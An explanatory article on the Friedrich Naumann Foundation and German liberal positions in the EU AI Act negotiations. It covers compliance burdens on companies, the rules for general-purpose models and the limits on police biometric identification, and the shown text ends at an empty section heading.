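# The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom and the EU AI Act negotiations

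## The foundation, its Brussels work and the law under negotiation

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom is a German political foundation that promotes liberalism and is close to the country's liberal party, the Free Democratic Party (FDP). The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. While the EU institutions negotiated the text, German liberals sought fewer burdens on companies that develop or use AI and strict limits on state surveillance. Although the foundation is close to the party, its own role is harder to establish, because most of the liberal statements on record come from politicians and partner organisations.

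### A foundation close to a party

Most of the larger German parties have a foundation of this kind. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, for example, is close to the Christian Democrats, and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation to the Social Democrats. Such foundations run political education, award scholarships, commission studies and keep offices abroad. They are funded mainly from the federal budget, and the money goes to them directly, not through the party. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted this arrangement in 1986, on the understanding that the foundations work independently of the parties.

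Theodor Heuss, the first president of the Federal Republic, established the Naumann Foundation in 1958. According to the encyclopedia article *Friedrich Naumann Foundation*, it is legally a registered association, is "associated with but independent of" the FDP, and receives funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Other federal ministries also fund the work of the party foundations, particularly the development ministry, which pays for projects abroad.

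The foundation is therefore not an organ of the FDP. It cannot commit the party to a position and may not campaign for the party. The imprint of Mirković's *AI for Human Rights Monitoring* (2025), an analysis the foundation published, bars parties and election workers from using the text for election advertising. But the foundation is not a neutral research institute either, since its stated purpose ties its work to the principles of liberalism and FDP politicians help run it. Its deputy chair in 2024 was Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former FDP federal justice minister and a long-standing opponent of automatic facial recognition in public places.

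### The Europe office and its liberal partners

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's European branch has offices in Brussels, Geneva, Madrid, Prague and Vilnius, according to the foundation's *About Us* page. The branch brings together EU experts, civil society and decision-makers, supplies speakers and commentaries to the media, and coordinates projects that the EU co-funds. It also runs campaigns with what it calls its liberal partners for the "rule of law, free markets and human rights". Both liberal aims in the AI Act debate are consistent with these goals, but the goals are too general to show what the foundation thought of any one article of the law.

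Artificial intelligence was not an obvious priority in Brussels. In spring 2024, around the time of the final votes on the AI Act, the office was still called European Dialogue. The news items on its page, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *European Union*, covered Chinese espionage in the European Parliament, NATO's 75th anniversary, solar supply chains and a foreign policy survey. By summer, they covered the Paris Olympics, the British election and the Hungarian presidency of the Council. Such pages show only the latest few items, so they are weak evidence about the previous three years. The focus on AI governance is in Geneva, according to the foundation's undated *Artificial Intelligence* page. Digital transformation belongs to a hub in Taipei, which the foundation reopened in 2021, according to its *Global Innovation Hub* page.

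The foundation is linked to Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, through the FDP, whose MEPs sit in the group. The foundation itself is not part of the group, which consists of elected members. It does work with organisations around the group, and in 2024 it supported a digital assembly of LYMEC, the European liberal youth organisation.

The foundation's cooperation with the European Liberal Forum is better documented. The Forum is the political foundation of ALDE, the European liberal party, and the European Parliament co-funds its publications. While the AI Act was still under negotiation, the Forum published Tomaževič, Ravšelj and Aristovnik's *Artificial Intelligence for human-centric society* (2023), which lists the Naumann Foundation and Zavod 14, a Slovenian organisation, as supporters. The Forum's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published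 after the law was adopted, lists the same two supporters in its imprint, along with a notice that the views in the book are the authors' alone. Such support is evidence that the foundation wanted a liberal debate on AI, but not that it agreed with any particular chapter.

### The law's course from 2021 to 2024

An EU regulation binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without a national law to carry it over. The Commission drafts it. Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, then each settle a position and work out a common text with the Commission in closed negotiations, the trilogue. The AI Act went through these steps:

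- **21 April 2021:** The Commission published its proposal. Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, called the draft unique in the world, as the EU's data protection law had been before it.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council agreed its position.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopted its position, with amendments that the Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, a text by a German civil liberties association, describes as extensive.
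- **8 December 2023:** The negotiators of Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in the trilogue. Much technical drafting remained for the following weeks, as Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) noted two days later.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament voted for the agreed text, the point at which *The Dawn of Regulated AI* (2024) sets the end of a long legislative process.
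- **21 May 2024:** The Council adopted it.
- **1 August 2024:** The Act entered into force. Most of its duties were to apply only after a transition of two years.

National governments took part in the negotiations through the Council, and the FDP was part of the German government from December 2021 to November 2024. German liberals could therefore argue their case through that government as well as in the European Parliament.

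### The risk tiers

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. In a speech explaining this approach, Nikolay (2024), a senior Commission official, gave emotion recognition as an example of a banned practice. Employers and schools may not use software that claims to read a person's feelings from biometric data, except for medical or safety purposes. Nikolay's reasons for the ban were that the technology does not work reliably and has no place where one side holds authority over the other.

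The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company may put such a system on the market only if it meets requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act requires transparency for systems such as chatbots, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters, like most everyday software, fall into the lowest tier, which carries few or no duties.

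General-purpose AI models do not fit this scheme well. A model that can write letters, program and summarise medical files has no single use by which a regulator could rate its risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, and the legislators added them during the negotiations. The final Act sets duties for these models in tiers based on computing power, as explained in *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a short guide from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme.

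Enforcement follows the same division. According to Mirković, the EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and can request technical documentation, investigate and order corrections, while national authorities supervise high-risk systems. Under the December 2023 deal, fines ranged from 7.5 million euros or 1.5% of turnover to 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

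The two liberal aims concern different parts of the law. Its cost to companies depends largely on how many uses count as high-risk and on what developers of general-purpose models must do. Its limits on state surveillance depend mainly on the bans, especially its rules on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. A liberal could therefore call for fewer duties and more bans without contradiction.

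### The foundation's own record on AI

No article, paper or Brussels event of the foundation's own on the AI Act can be traced for the years 2021 to 2024, although its offices publish so widely that some may exist. Its traceable work on AI near the period is more general, and the one text that discusses the Act came after the negotiations:

- **27 May 2024:** *Democracy and AI*, a study by Nikolai Horn and Matthieu Binder of iRights.Lab, a German think tank on digital policy. The foundation published it at re:publica, a conference on digital society, with a panel on which Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger and the iRights.Lab team were to speak. Its subject is the use of AI to strengthen democracy.
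- **2025:** "AI for Human Rights: Smarter, Faster, Fairer Monitoring", a workshop at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The foundation's Human Rights Hub organised it with the Geneva Human Rights Platform.
- **December 2025:** *AI for Human Rights Monitoring*, by Milica Mirković, a research consultant at the Geneva Academy. Patrick Reiland of the Human Rights Hub edited it. Some of its content comes from the Geneva workshop.

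The Europe office's calendar for autumn 2024 lists nothing on the AI Act. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation announced a pub quiz, the launch of a report on Europe in 2050 and an event on the sexual exploitation of children in tourism.

The May 2024 study appeared six days after the Council adopted the AI Act, yet the foundation's article about the study, by van Doren (2024) in *Democracy and AI*, does not mention the law. Horn and Binder examined 30 cases from around the world, including Dozorro, a Ukrainian application that looks for public tenders prone to corruption, and a German system that detects billing fraud in health care. Van Doren complained that the debate about AI is dominated by extreme positions, some exaggerating the threats and others the benefits, and presented better digitalisation, including AI, as a way for an overstretched German state to regain trust. The foundation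 was thus willing to promote the use of AI by public authorities, even by investigators. Van Doren's test for any application, taken from the German Ethics Council, was whether it expands or diminishes people's authorship of their own actions.

Mirković's favourable analysis is the clearest text on the Act that the foundation is known to have published. She counted the Act among the EU's strengths and called it "one of the most comprehensive AI frameworks globally". Her analysis focused on human rights work, where AI can search satellite images for destroyed villages or compare government reports with those of independent groups. She mentioned the law's burden on companies only in passing, as the difficulty of working under conflicting rules in Europe and the United States. Mirković, an outside consultant, wrote the text two years after the trilogue deal, so it is very weak evidence of what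 the foundation wanted from the negotiators in 2023, though it is good evidence of what the foundation was ready to print in 2025.

Because so little comes from the foundation itself, an account of the liberal position has to draw on three kinds of source, which support different conclusions. The foundation's own texts and events are the best evidence of its view, even when outsiders wrote the texts. Publications it supported, such as the European Liberal Forum's books, show which discussions it helped to pay for. Statements by liberal politicians are evidence of what those politicians wanted and, if a party or group formally adopted them, of what it wanted too.

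### The liberal politicians at the table

In January 2023, after the Council had adopted its position and before Parliament had, the FDP's members in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, set out their view in the FDP-Fraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023). They expressly welcomed a uniform European legal framework because it could give developers and users more legal certainty, but said the regulation had to be open to different technologies, friendly to innovation and compatible with fundamental rights. The foundation had no formal part in this party document.

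The leading FDP voice in Brussels was Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament. She was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur for the Act, which meant she negotiated it for her political group alongside the lead negotiators. Her position was unusual because one of the two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, also came from Renew. The other was the Social Democrat Brando Benifei. Two committees shared responsibility for the Act. Tudorache led for the civil liberties committee, and Hahn handled it for Renew in the internal market committee.

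Tudorache had negotiated the December deal and stood by it. In January 2024 his fellow liberal Hahn led the FDP's opposition to it, mainly because of its provisions on biometric recognition in public spaces, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported. Her objections therefore do not represent Renew as a whole.

The documented link between Hahn and the foundation is loose. In November 2025 Hahn, by then president of the ALDE Party, contributed a text to the European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), a study with recommendations on AI policy. In its introduction, Maartje Schulz recalled a study trip to the United States with the Naumann Foundation. The trip connects the foundation to Schulz, and to Hahn only because both contributed to the same publication.

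## Burdens on companies and rules for general-purpose models

The foundation's own texts contain little about what the AI Act would cost companies. In May 2024, van Doren called for a balanced debate about AI, a position compatible with almost any law. A contribution to the European Liberal Forum's 2025 study on AI policy was more direct and urged Europe to "empower our innovators instead of overburdening them with complex compliance". However, it appeared more than a year after the Act entered into force and expresses a partner's view, not the foundation's. The liberal arguments made during the negotiations come from politicians.

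### The liberal case for lighter duties

On 2 December 2021 the ALDE Party discussed the proposal at an event it co-hosted with the American software company Adobe. According to the ALDE Party's *Final Stakeholder Series event of the year* (2021), Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal MEP, wanted the law to address the use of AI and not the technology. She warned that a burdensome and unpredictable process could hold companies back "without actually providing better protection". Hahn added that politicians tend to overregulate recent developments and, in this case, might not even understand the potential of what they were regulating.

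The distinction between use and technology matters because the same technique can serve very different purposes. Software that sorts holiday photographs may work much like software that sorts job applications, but only a mistake with the applications can keep someone from getting a job. A law that regulates uses would therefore not cover the photo software.

The FDP's members in the Bundestag worked this idea out in the most detail. In the FDP-Bundestagsfraktion's *Positionspapier KI-Verordnung* (2023) they asked for:

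- **A narrow definition of AI.** The law should cover only systems that use machine learning or knowledge-based methods and carry risks specific to AI. Ordinary software should stay outside it.
- **A short high-risk list.** Systems that endanger neither fundamental rights, health nor product safety should not be on it, and the Commission should be able to downgrade a system that turns out to be harmless.
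- **Relief for start-ups.** Most companies should be able to check their own compliance without new external testing bodies. The Commission should publish practical guides in good time, because few start-ups have a legal department.
- **Useful regulatory sandboxes.** Within these supervised tests, authorities should apply data protection law and the AI Act itself more flexibly, and record what they learn for later revisions.
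- **Limited duties for general-purpose AI.** Original developers should meet realistic requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and pass the information on to companies that build products. Open-source developers should answer only for their own part.

To support their case, the FDP members cited a 2022 study by the industry association Bitkom, which found that only 5% of German companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI. They added that experts thought AI could raise German economic output by more than 11% within the decade. The AI Act cannot have caused the low rate of use, because it did not yet exist. At most, the rate suggests that small German companies were already slow to adopt AI and that new costs could slow them further.

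On 11 May 2023 Parliament's two lead committees adopted their version of the law, and Hahn called it a liberal success. In a statement published by the ALDE Party (2023), she credited "liberal pressure" for Parliament's approach to general-purpose and generative AI, which relied on quality standards instead of banning such systems or classifying all of them as high-risk. She also named stronger sandboxes as one of her priorities.

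Her description of the text was accurate. *The EU AI Act* (2023), a paper by the KI Bundesverband, an industry association critical of Parliament's version, also noted that the text did not automatically classify such models as high-risk. It is less certain how much credit liberals deserve for this. In February 2023 the two lead negotiators, one of them the liberal Tudorache, had proposed adding programs that write complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk list, so some of the resistance Hahn met came from her own political group.

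German industry did not share Hahn's satisfaction. When the full Parliament adopted its position in June, the KI Bundesverband (2023) complained of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. Hahn had settled for a compromise that imposed more duties than the association's members wanted.

### A small firm that ranks job applicants

The high-risk rules would affect, for example, a firm with twenty employees that sells employers software to read job applications and rank the applicants.

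The Commission's 2021 proposal listed software for selecting job applicants in Annex III, which automatically made it high-risk. Before selling such software, a firm would have to assess the product's risks, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. It would also have to give employers instructions, make human oversight possible, test the software's accuracy and security, and set up a quality management system with written procedures and responsibilities for all of this work. The firm could then check its own compliance, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the product in an EU database. For this software, the Commission had already proposed the self-assessment that the FDP wanted.

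Parliament's position of June 2023 kept recruitment on the list, but a listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A firm that saw no such risk could send its reasons to the national authority, which would have three months to object. The firm could start selling in the meantime, but risked a fine if it had misclassified its system. A firm whose ranking of applicants decides who gets an interview would have had difficulty arguing that its system posed no significant risk, so its duties would have stayed much the same.

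The KI Bundesverband welcomed the added condition but found the term "significant risk" unclear. It objected to treating all of employment and education as high-risk and wanted to limit the list to crucial areas such as critical infrastructure and essential services. One member, the video training company Retorio, feared that its software for teaching employees compliance rules would fall under the duties for high-risk systems. The association's proposal would have helped Retorio, but it would probably also have exempted the software that ranks applicants, who would then have lost the protection those duties gave them.

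The final 2024 text replaced the notification with an exemption in Article 6(3). A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
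- It only prepares for an assessment that the list covers.

A system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate them, for example their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants does this, so the firm cannot use the exemption even if a recruiter makes the final choice. If the same firm sold a tool that only converts CVs into a common format or finds duplicate applications, it could probably rely on the first condition. It would not need permission, but under the 2024 text it would have to write down its assessment before the sale, register the product and show the assessment to an authority on request. An authority that disagreed could order the firm to comply and fine it if it had deliberately avoided the rules.

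The final Act eases some requirements for a small firm that makes ranking software but does not exempt it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and their maximum fines are lower. Under the 2024 text, only companies with fewer than ten employees could simplify parts of their quality management, so this firm did not qualify. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* that the EU has since postponed important rules.

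German liberals had a particular interest in recruitment software. The FDP parliamentary group's *Chancen künstlicher Intelligenz umfassend nutzen* (2023) called for incentives to develop AI that matches job seekers with vacancies, because it could shorten unemployment and help companies fill posts. The group also wanted this software to use neutral and comprehensible criteria, protect data and avoid discrimination. Meeting those conditions would take much of the same work as meeting the Act's duties on data, documentation and oversight. The disagreement over recruitment software was therefore more about how companies should prove and document compliance than about what good software should do.

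Liberals placed more hope in sandboxes than in any other form of help. The Commission's proposal let member states decide whether to set one up. Parliament wanted at least one in every country, and the final Act requires this. The ranking firm would have priority access, normally free of charge. If it followed the authority's guidance in good faith, it would not face administrative fines for breaches during the test, but it would still be liable for damage to others. The FDP got only part of the flexible data protection it hoped for. The Act lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for other purposes only when they develop systems in the public interest, in fields such as health and energy, which do not include commercial recruitment.

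### What compliance would cost

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. Checking compliance would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. Companies using such a system would spend another 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

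The study behind the impact assessment also contained much higher figures. Its researchers, from the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated costs of about 29,000 euros a year per system for a company that had none of the required measures in place. A new quality management system would cost between 193,000 and 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used these higher figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy 31 billion euros over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. By its calculation, a company with a turnover of 10 million euros would pay up to 400,000 euros for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. CEPS researchers, some of whom wrote the original study, objected that this treated a maximum as the normal case.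 Many companies already have a quality management system or do some of the required work anyway, and most AI systems would not be high-risk.

The CEPS researchers have the better argument about the total cost to the economy, because the think tank applied the cost of high-risk systems to far too much of the market. The cost to an individual firm depends on the quality procedures it already has. A manufacturer of medical devices can extend its existing procedures, but the twenty-person recruitment firm may have none, so its first-year bill could be much closer to 400,000 euros than to the Commission's average.

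The share of AI systems that count as high-risk is also disputed. The impact assessment assumed 5 to 15%, but Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) found that 33 to 50% of the systems at 113 European AI start-ups would have fallen into that category. Of the venture capital funds surveyed, 73% expected the law to make European AI start-ups less competitive, according to the Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022). These results show real anxiety, but they are a poor forecast of the final law's reach because respondents judged an unfinished text, before Article 6(3) existed, and start-ups worried about regulation had more reason to take part.

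Later analysis is closer to the Commission on this point. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) expected high-risk uses to be a small minority and noted that companies need only reduce risks as far as is reasonable. But he thought the main burden would come from the substantive requirements rather than the reporting, so cutting paperwork would bring limited relief. He added that per-system cost estimates miss the risk to investors that the Commission will add a product's use to the high-risk list, imposing expensive duties after the money is spent.

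### General-purpose models after ChatGPT

None of the 2021 estimates covered separate duties for general-purpose models, because the Commission had proposed none. National governments had been working on rules for general-purpose systems for about a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before the Council adopted its position. The release made the issue urgent. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts that Gabriele Mazzini, the proposal's main drafter at the Commission, later blamed some of the law's problems on the "enormous time pressure" that followed.

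The Council wanted to apply requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and to leave the details to a later Commission act. Parliament instead wrote a separate list of duties for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. According to the KI Bundesverband, these duties covered data governance, performance, energy use and technical documentation. They were the "quality standards" Hahn had praised.

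Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German model developer Aleph Alpha, rejected them in the association's paper. He argued that Parliament was shifting responsibility to the wrong company, since a developer cannot reduce risks or prevent bias without knowing what customers will do with the model. This applied the liberal argument about uses and technology to the models themselves. In October 2023, the lobby group Allied for Startups (2023) complained of a "tsunami of EU regulations" and listed the calls to cover general-purpose models among the threats to small companies.

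In November 2023 France and Germany opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the trilogue, and Italy joined them in a common paper. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, at first without penalties for breaches. They argued that the risk lay in the application, not the technology. Volker Wissing, the FDP's digital minister, publicly welcomed the agreement. It went further in opposing regulation than the FDP's Bundestag members had in January, when they accepted requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for the original developers. France and Germany also had companies to protect. *Not regulating AI should be out of the question* (Shrishak, 2023) points out that Germany was supporting Aleph Alpha and France was backing Mistral, whose public affairs representative was a former French digital minister.

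Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, replied that an exemption for model developers would harm the companies it was supposed to help. He gave the example of a health care provider that uses a general-purpose model as a chatbot. If it gives patients false information, the provider may have to fix the chatbot but lacks access to the training data and other information it would need. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized companies, also asked for a fair division of responsibility that would not unduly burden users of such models.

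The recruitment firm would face the same problem if it built its ranking on another company's model. It would have to test for bias and document a product whose most important component it could not inspect. Opponents of the rules provided some evidence of this dependence. In the KI Bundesverband's paper, an engineer at the company super.AI asked whether her firm could keep using OpenAI's model if it suspected that OpenAI had broken the rules. She feared that the Act would force the firm to return to its own weaker models.

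Andrulis and Shrishak were each right about different risks. Only the recruitment firm can find out whether its ranking puts older applicants at a disadvantage with a particular employer, but it has to rely on the model's developer to describe the training data and the weaknesses found in testing. If developers were exempt, they would have no duty to share that information. Full high-risk duties, however, would make them answer for uses they cannot foresee.

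The December 2023 deal combined basic duties for all developers, a lighter regime for open-source models and stricter rules for models with systemic risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. The basic duties require a developer to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are largely exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses a systemic risk.

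Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

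Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough sign of danger. *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the computing limit somewhat arbitrary but noted that all current frontier models exceed it. The stricter duties therefore fall mainly on large companies. A commentary in Fortune (2025) put their number at about ten worldwide and dismissed the idea that they could not afford independent safety tests. That is a good answer to the claim that these duties crush start-ups, but Meyers also doubted that the law assigns responsibility well, because developers now train models on the output of other companies' models and may be unable to give the assurances the Act demands.

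Critics also point to Europe's weak position in AI. American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, according to Silicon Continent, which expected the Act to widen the gap. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so the cost of complying with them cannot explain the 2024 gap, although fear of the coming rules may have discouraged some investors.

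## Biometric surveillance and fundamental rights

German liberals wanted tighter limits on police use of facial recognition than the Commission or most national governments did. The foundation has no traceable text or event from the negotiation years devoted to facial recognition, but it published work on state surveillance in general. Its deputy chair had taken a firm position before the Commission proposed the Act.

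### The foundation's work on surveillance

In January 2020 the German interior minister, Horst Seehofer, dropped a plan to let the federal police use facial recognition at places such as airports and railway stations. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger welcomed the decision in an FDP article, *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* (2020), which identified her by her office at the foundation. She argued that automatic recognition reverses the burden of proof in public space and invites abuse, and she called a comprehensive ban on intelligent video surveillance the only logical conclusion. Her statement is the closest to a foundation position, but it is one officer's view, published on a party website.

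In December 2021 YouGov (2021) interviewed 2,215 adults in Germany for the foundation. In public, 27% felt watched, compared with 56% on social media and 52% when shopping online. While 57% believed the state wanted as much information as possible about citizens to fight crime, 81% suspected large digital companies of collecting data to influence behaviour. These answers give little support to the idea that Germans feared the state more than companies. But YouGov did not ask about facial recognition, and ordinary station cameras in Germany did not recognise faces at the time.

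The foundation's most substantial work on the subject followed a month later. *Überwachungsbarometer für Deutschland* (Poscher, Kilchling and Landerer, 2022), which it commissioned from researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, proposes a way to measure the total burden of state surveillance. Legislators usually judge each new power separately, although citizens are subject to all of them at once. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court told legislators to consider existing data collections before creating new ones. The proposed index combines how often authorities use a power with how deeply it intrudes. The researchers rated intrusion by 16 criteria, including secrecy, duration and whether a judge must approve the measure.

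The examples in their summary include telephone tapping, bank data and air passenger data, but not facial recognition. The method still suits the later dispute over the AI Act, in which judicial approval was a central issue. The institute has since put the barometer online with 5,256 statutory powers, according to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*.

### Why liberals wanted stricter rules for the state

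Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with those of stored faces. A phone does this on the device, with its owner's consent. Police systems can compare the faces of everyone in a crowd with a database without asking anyone. *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023), a policy brief from the Berlin civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch, also explains this difference. People can delete an app, but they cannot easily hide their faces in public, and the state can arrest them.

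Anonymity was the FDP's main concern. Konstantin Kuhle, one of its home affairs politicians, warned in 2020 that identifying strangers by matching them with public photographs would be a dramatic attack on privacy. Such identification does harm even without an arrest, because a record of who visited a clinic, a mosque or a political party meeting reveals a great deal about people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

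Such records can also discourage people from protesting. Werdermann (2025), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf der Fraktion der CDU und der Fraktion der SPD*, a legal opinion on a Berlin police bill, described this effect for searches of existing photographs. Demonstrators cannot know who will later search pictures of them, or why. In Hungary, the government planned to use facial recognition to identify participants in the Budapest Pride parade, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*. In Germany, Rochel (2026) reported in *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* that a police officer investigating pro-Palestinian activists in Ulm had allegedly also used it to identify uninvolved demonstrators.

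Errors are the third concern. In a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the federal police reported a hit rate of about 80% and a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. If 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and one of them is the suspect, these rates would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. If the false alarm rate fell to one in a million, there would be only about one false alarm every ten days.

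Better software therefore weakens the argument from errors but strengthens the other two. A system that never makes mistakes would end anonymity more completely than one that often does, so liberals who objected to the loss of anonymity had no reason to accept accuracy standards in place of a ban.

### The case for police use

National governments and conservative members of Parliament wanted exceptions for cases in which a delay could lead to deaths. The exceptions the Commission had proposed, described in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung im öffentlichen Raum* (2021), covered missing children and other potential victims, serious threats including terrorist attacks, and suspects of listed crimes. The European People's Party, the Christian Democratic group in Parliament, tried to restore exceptions for live recognition in the June 2023 plenary vote but failed.

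A kidnapped child is the hardest case for supporters of a complete ban. Police officers already compare everyone who passes with a photograph. Software does the same work faster, and a court can limit the search to a few stations and a few hours. An officer can check each alarm before anyone approaches the child or the kidnapper.

There are also strong arguments for searches after the event. In February 2024 German police arrested Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the left-wing terrorist Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about thirty years. Months earlier, a journalist had used a commercial face search engine to find recent photographs of her.

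Even a short search needs cameras and software that remain in place afterwards. Rosamunde Van Brakel argued in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* that once national law permits live searches, authorities can install the equipment widely, even if they may switch it on only under certain conditions. Her objection does not refute the case for using live searches to find a kidnapped child, but it means the benefit has to justify permanent equipment that a later government could use for other purposes.

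### A police search under four versions of the law

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and runs towards a railway station. The shop's camera has recorded his face. Police first want the station's cameras to look for him live, and a week later they want to search stored recordings to find out where he went. The answer changed during the negotiations:

| Version | Live cameras | Stored recordings |
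|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Suspects of 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years; a court or independent authority approves, afterwards if urgent | No list of crimes and no approval required by the Act |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Banned | Serious crimes named in the EU treaties, such as terrorism and human trafficking; a court approves in advance |
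| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Suspects of listed serious crimes; a court approves in advance | Suspects or convicted offenders in cases of serious crime; a court approves in advance |
| Final Act, 2024 | Suspects of 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years; a court or independent authority approves, with a request within 24 hours if urgent | Any criminal offence; a court or administrative authority approves, with a request within 48 hours at the latest, but no approval for a first identification |

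The Commission's proposal would have let police search for the robber live if national law allowed it, because armed robbery was on the list. FIREU, a research institute for EU law in Frankfurt an der Oder, explained that the ban covered only identification without significant delay. The Act would have treated software used to search the stored recordings as a high-risk system but left approval of the search to other laws. Melchior, the Danish liberal, later described the proposed ban as "riddled with loopholes".

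Parliament's version would have stopped both searches. It banned live recognition for every crime, and the treaties' list of serious crimes does not include an armed robbery by one man acting alone. Police officers would have had to watch the recordings themselves. Hahn welcomed the ban in May 2023 as a defence against "conservative surveillance wishes", and said that China had shown why such technology "has no place in a liberal democracy", according to the ALDE Party. The drawback of that position is that police in the robbery case would have lost a useful tool, even with a judge's permission.

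The December deal would have allowed both searches with a court's approval. The final Act also allows both, but under different conditions. National law must permit the live search, and police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. In an urgent case, police can start before approval, but they must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses.

The rules for the recordings depend on what police already know. If they compare the face from the shop with their own photographs to identify the robber, they need no approval under the Act, as long as objective facts link the face to the crime. Once they know his name and want to trace him through the station's recordings, they must request approval within 48 hours. In both searches, they may not take a decision that harms him legally based on the software's result alone.

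The final Act differs most from the December deal on minor crimes. If the man had stolen a bottle of perfume instead of robbing a jeweller, live recognition would have been illegal under all four versions. The final Act permits a search of the recordings, which Parliament's position and the December deal would have ruled out because shoplifting is not a serious crime.

### The coalition agreement and the January 2024 dispute

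The FDP had promised voters more than the final Act delivered. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the FDP agreed to guarantee a right to anonymity in public spaces and online, and said they wanted European law to rule out biometric recognition in public. An open letter published by the Humanistische Union later quoted the agreement to criticise the government. The clause was only a political promise, and the German government did not insist on it in Brussels. It supported the Council's position of December 2022, which kept exceptions for live police searches.

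In January 2024, Hahn objected to the rules for stored recordings. Spain, which held the Council presidency at the time of the December deal, had drafted the full legal text after it. The 22 December draft contained the looser rules, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Hahn said they could permit a disproportionate use of biometric identification otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China. Table.Media reported that she found it "unspeakable" that Spain had let the text depart from the agreement on crucial points.

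Hahn had good grounds for saying that the text had changed. Parliament's announcement in December had limited searches of recordings to serious crime and mentioned prior approval by a court. The later text dropped that limit and allowed an administrative authority to give approval, in some cases after the search had begun. Other members of Parliament who had fought for restrictions also objected, according to *Remote Biometric Identification*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.

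Her comparison with China went too far. The final Act forbids police to search recordings in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Biometric Update's summary that police could use the technology without court approval is also too broad, because it is fully accurate only for the first identification of a suspect. That exception is still important, since the first identification is the step that names an unknown person in a crowd.

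The dispute did not change the outcome. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all member states, including Germany's, approved the text, although the FDP held the German justice and digital ministries.

### The vote in March 2024

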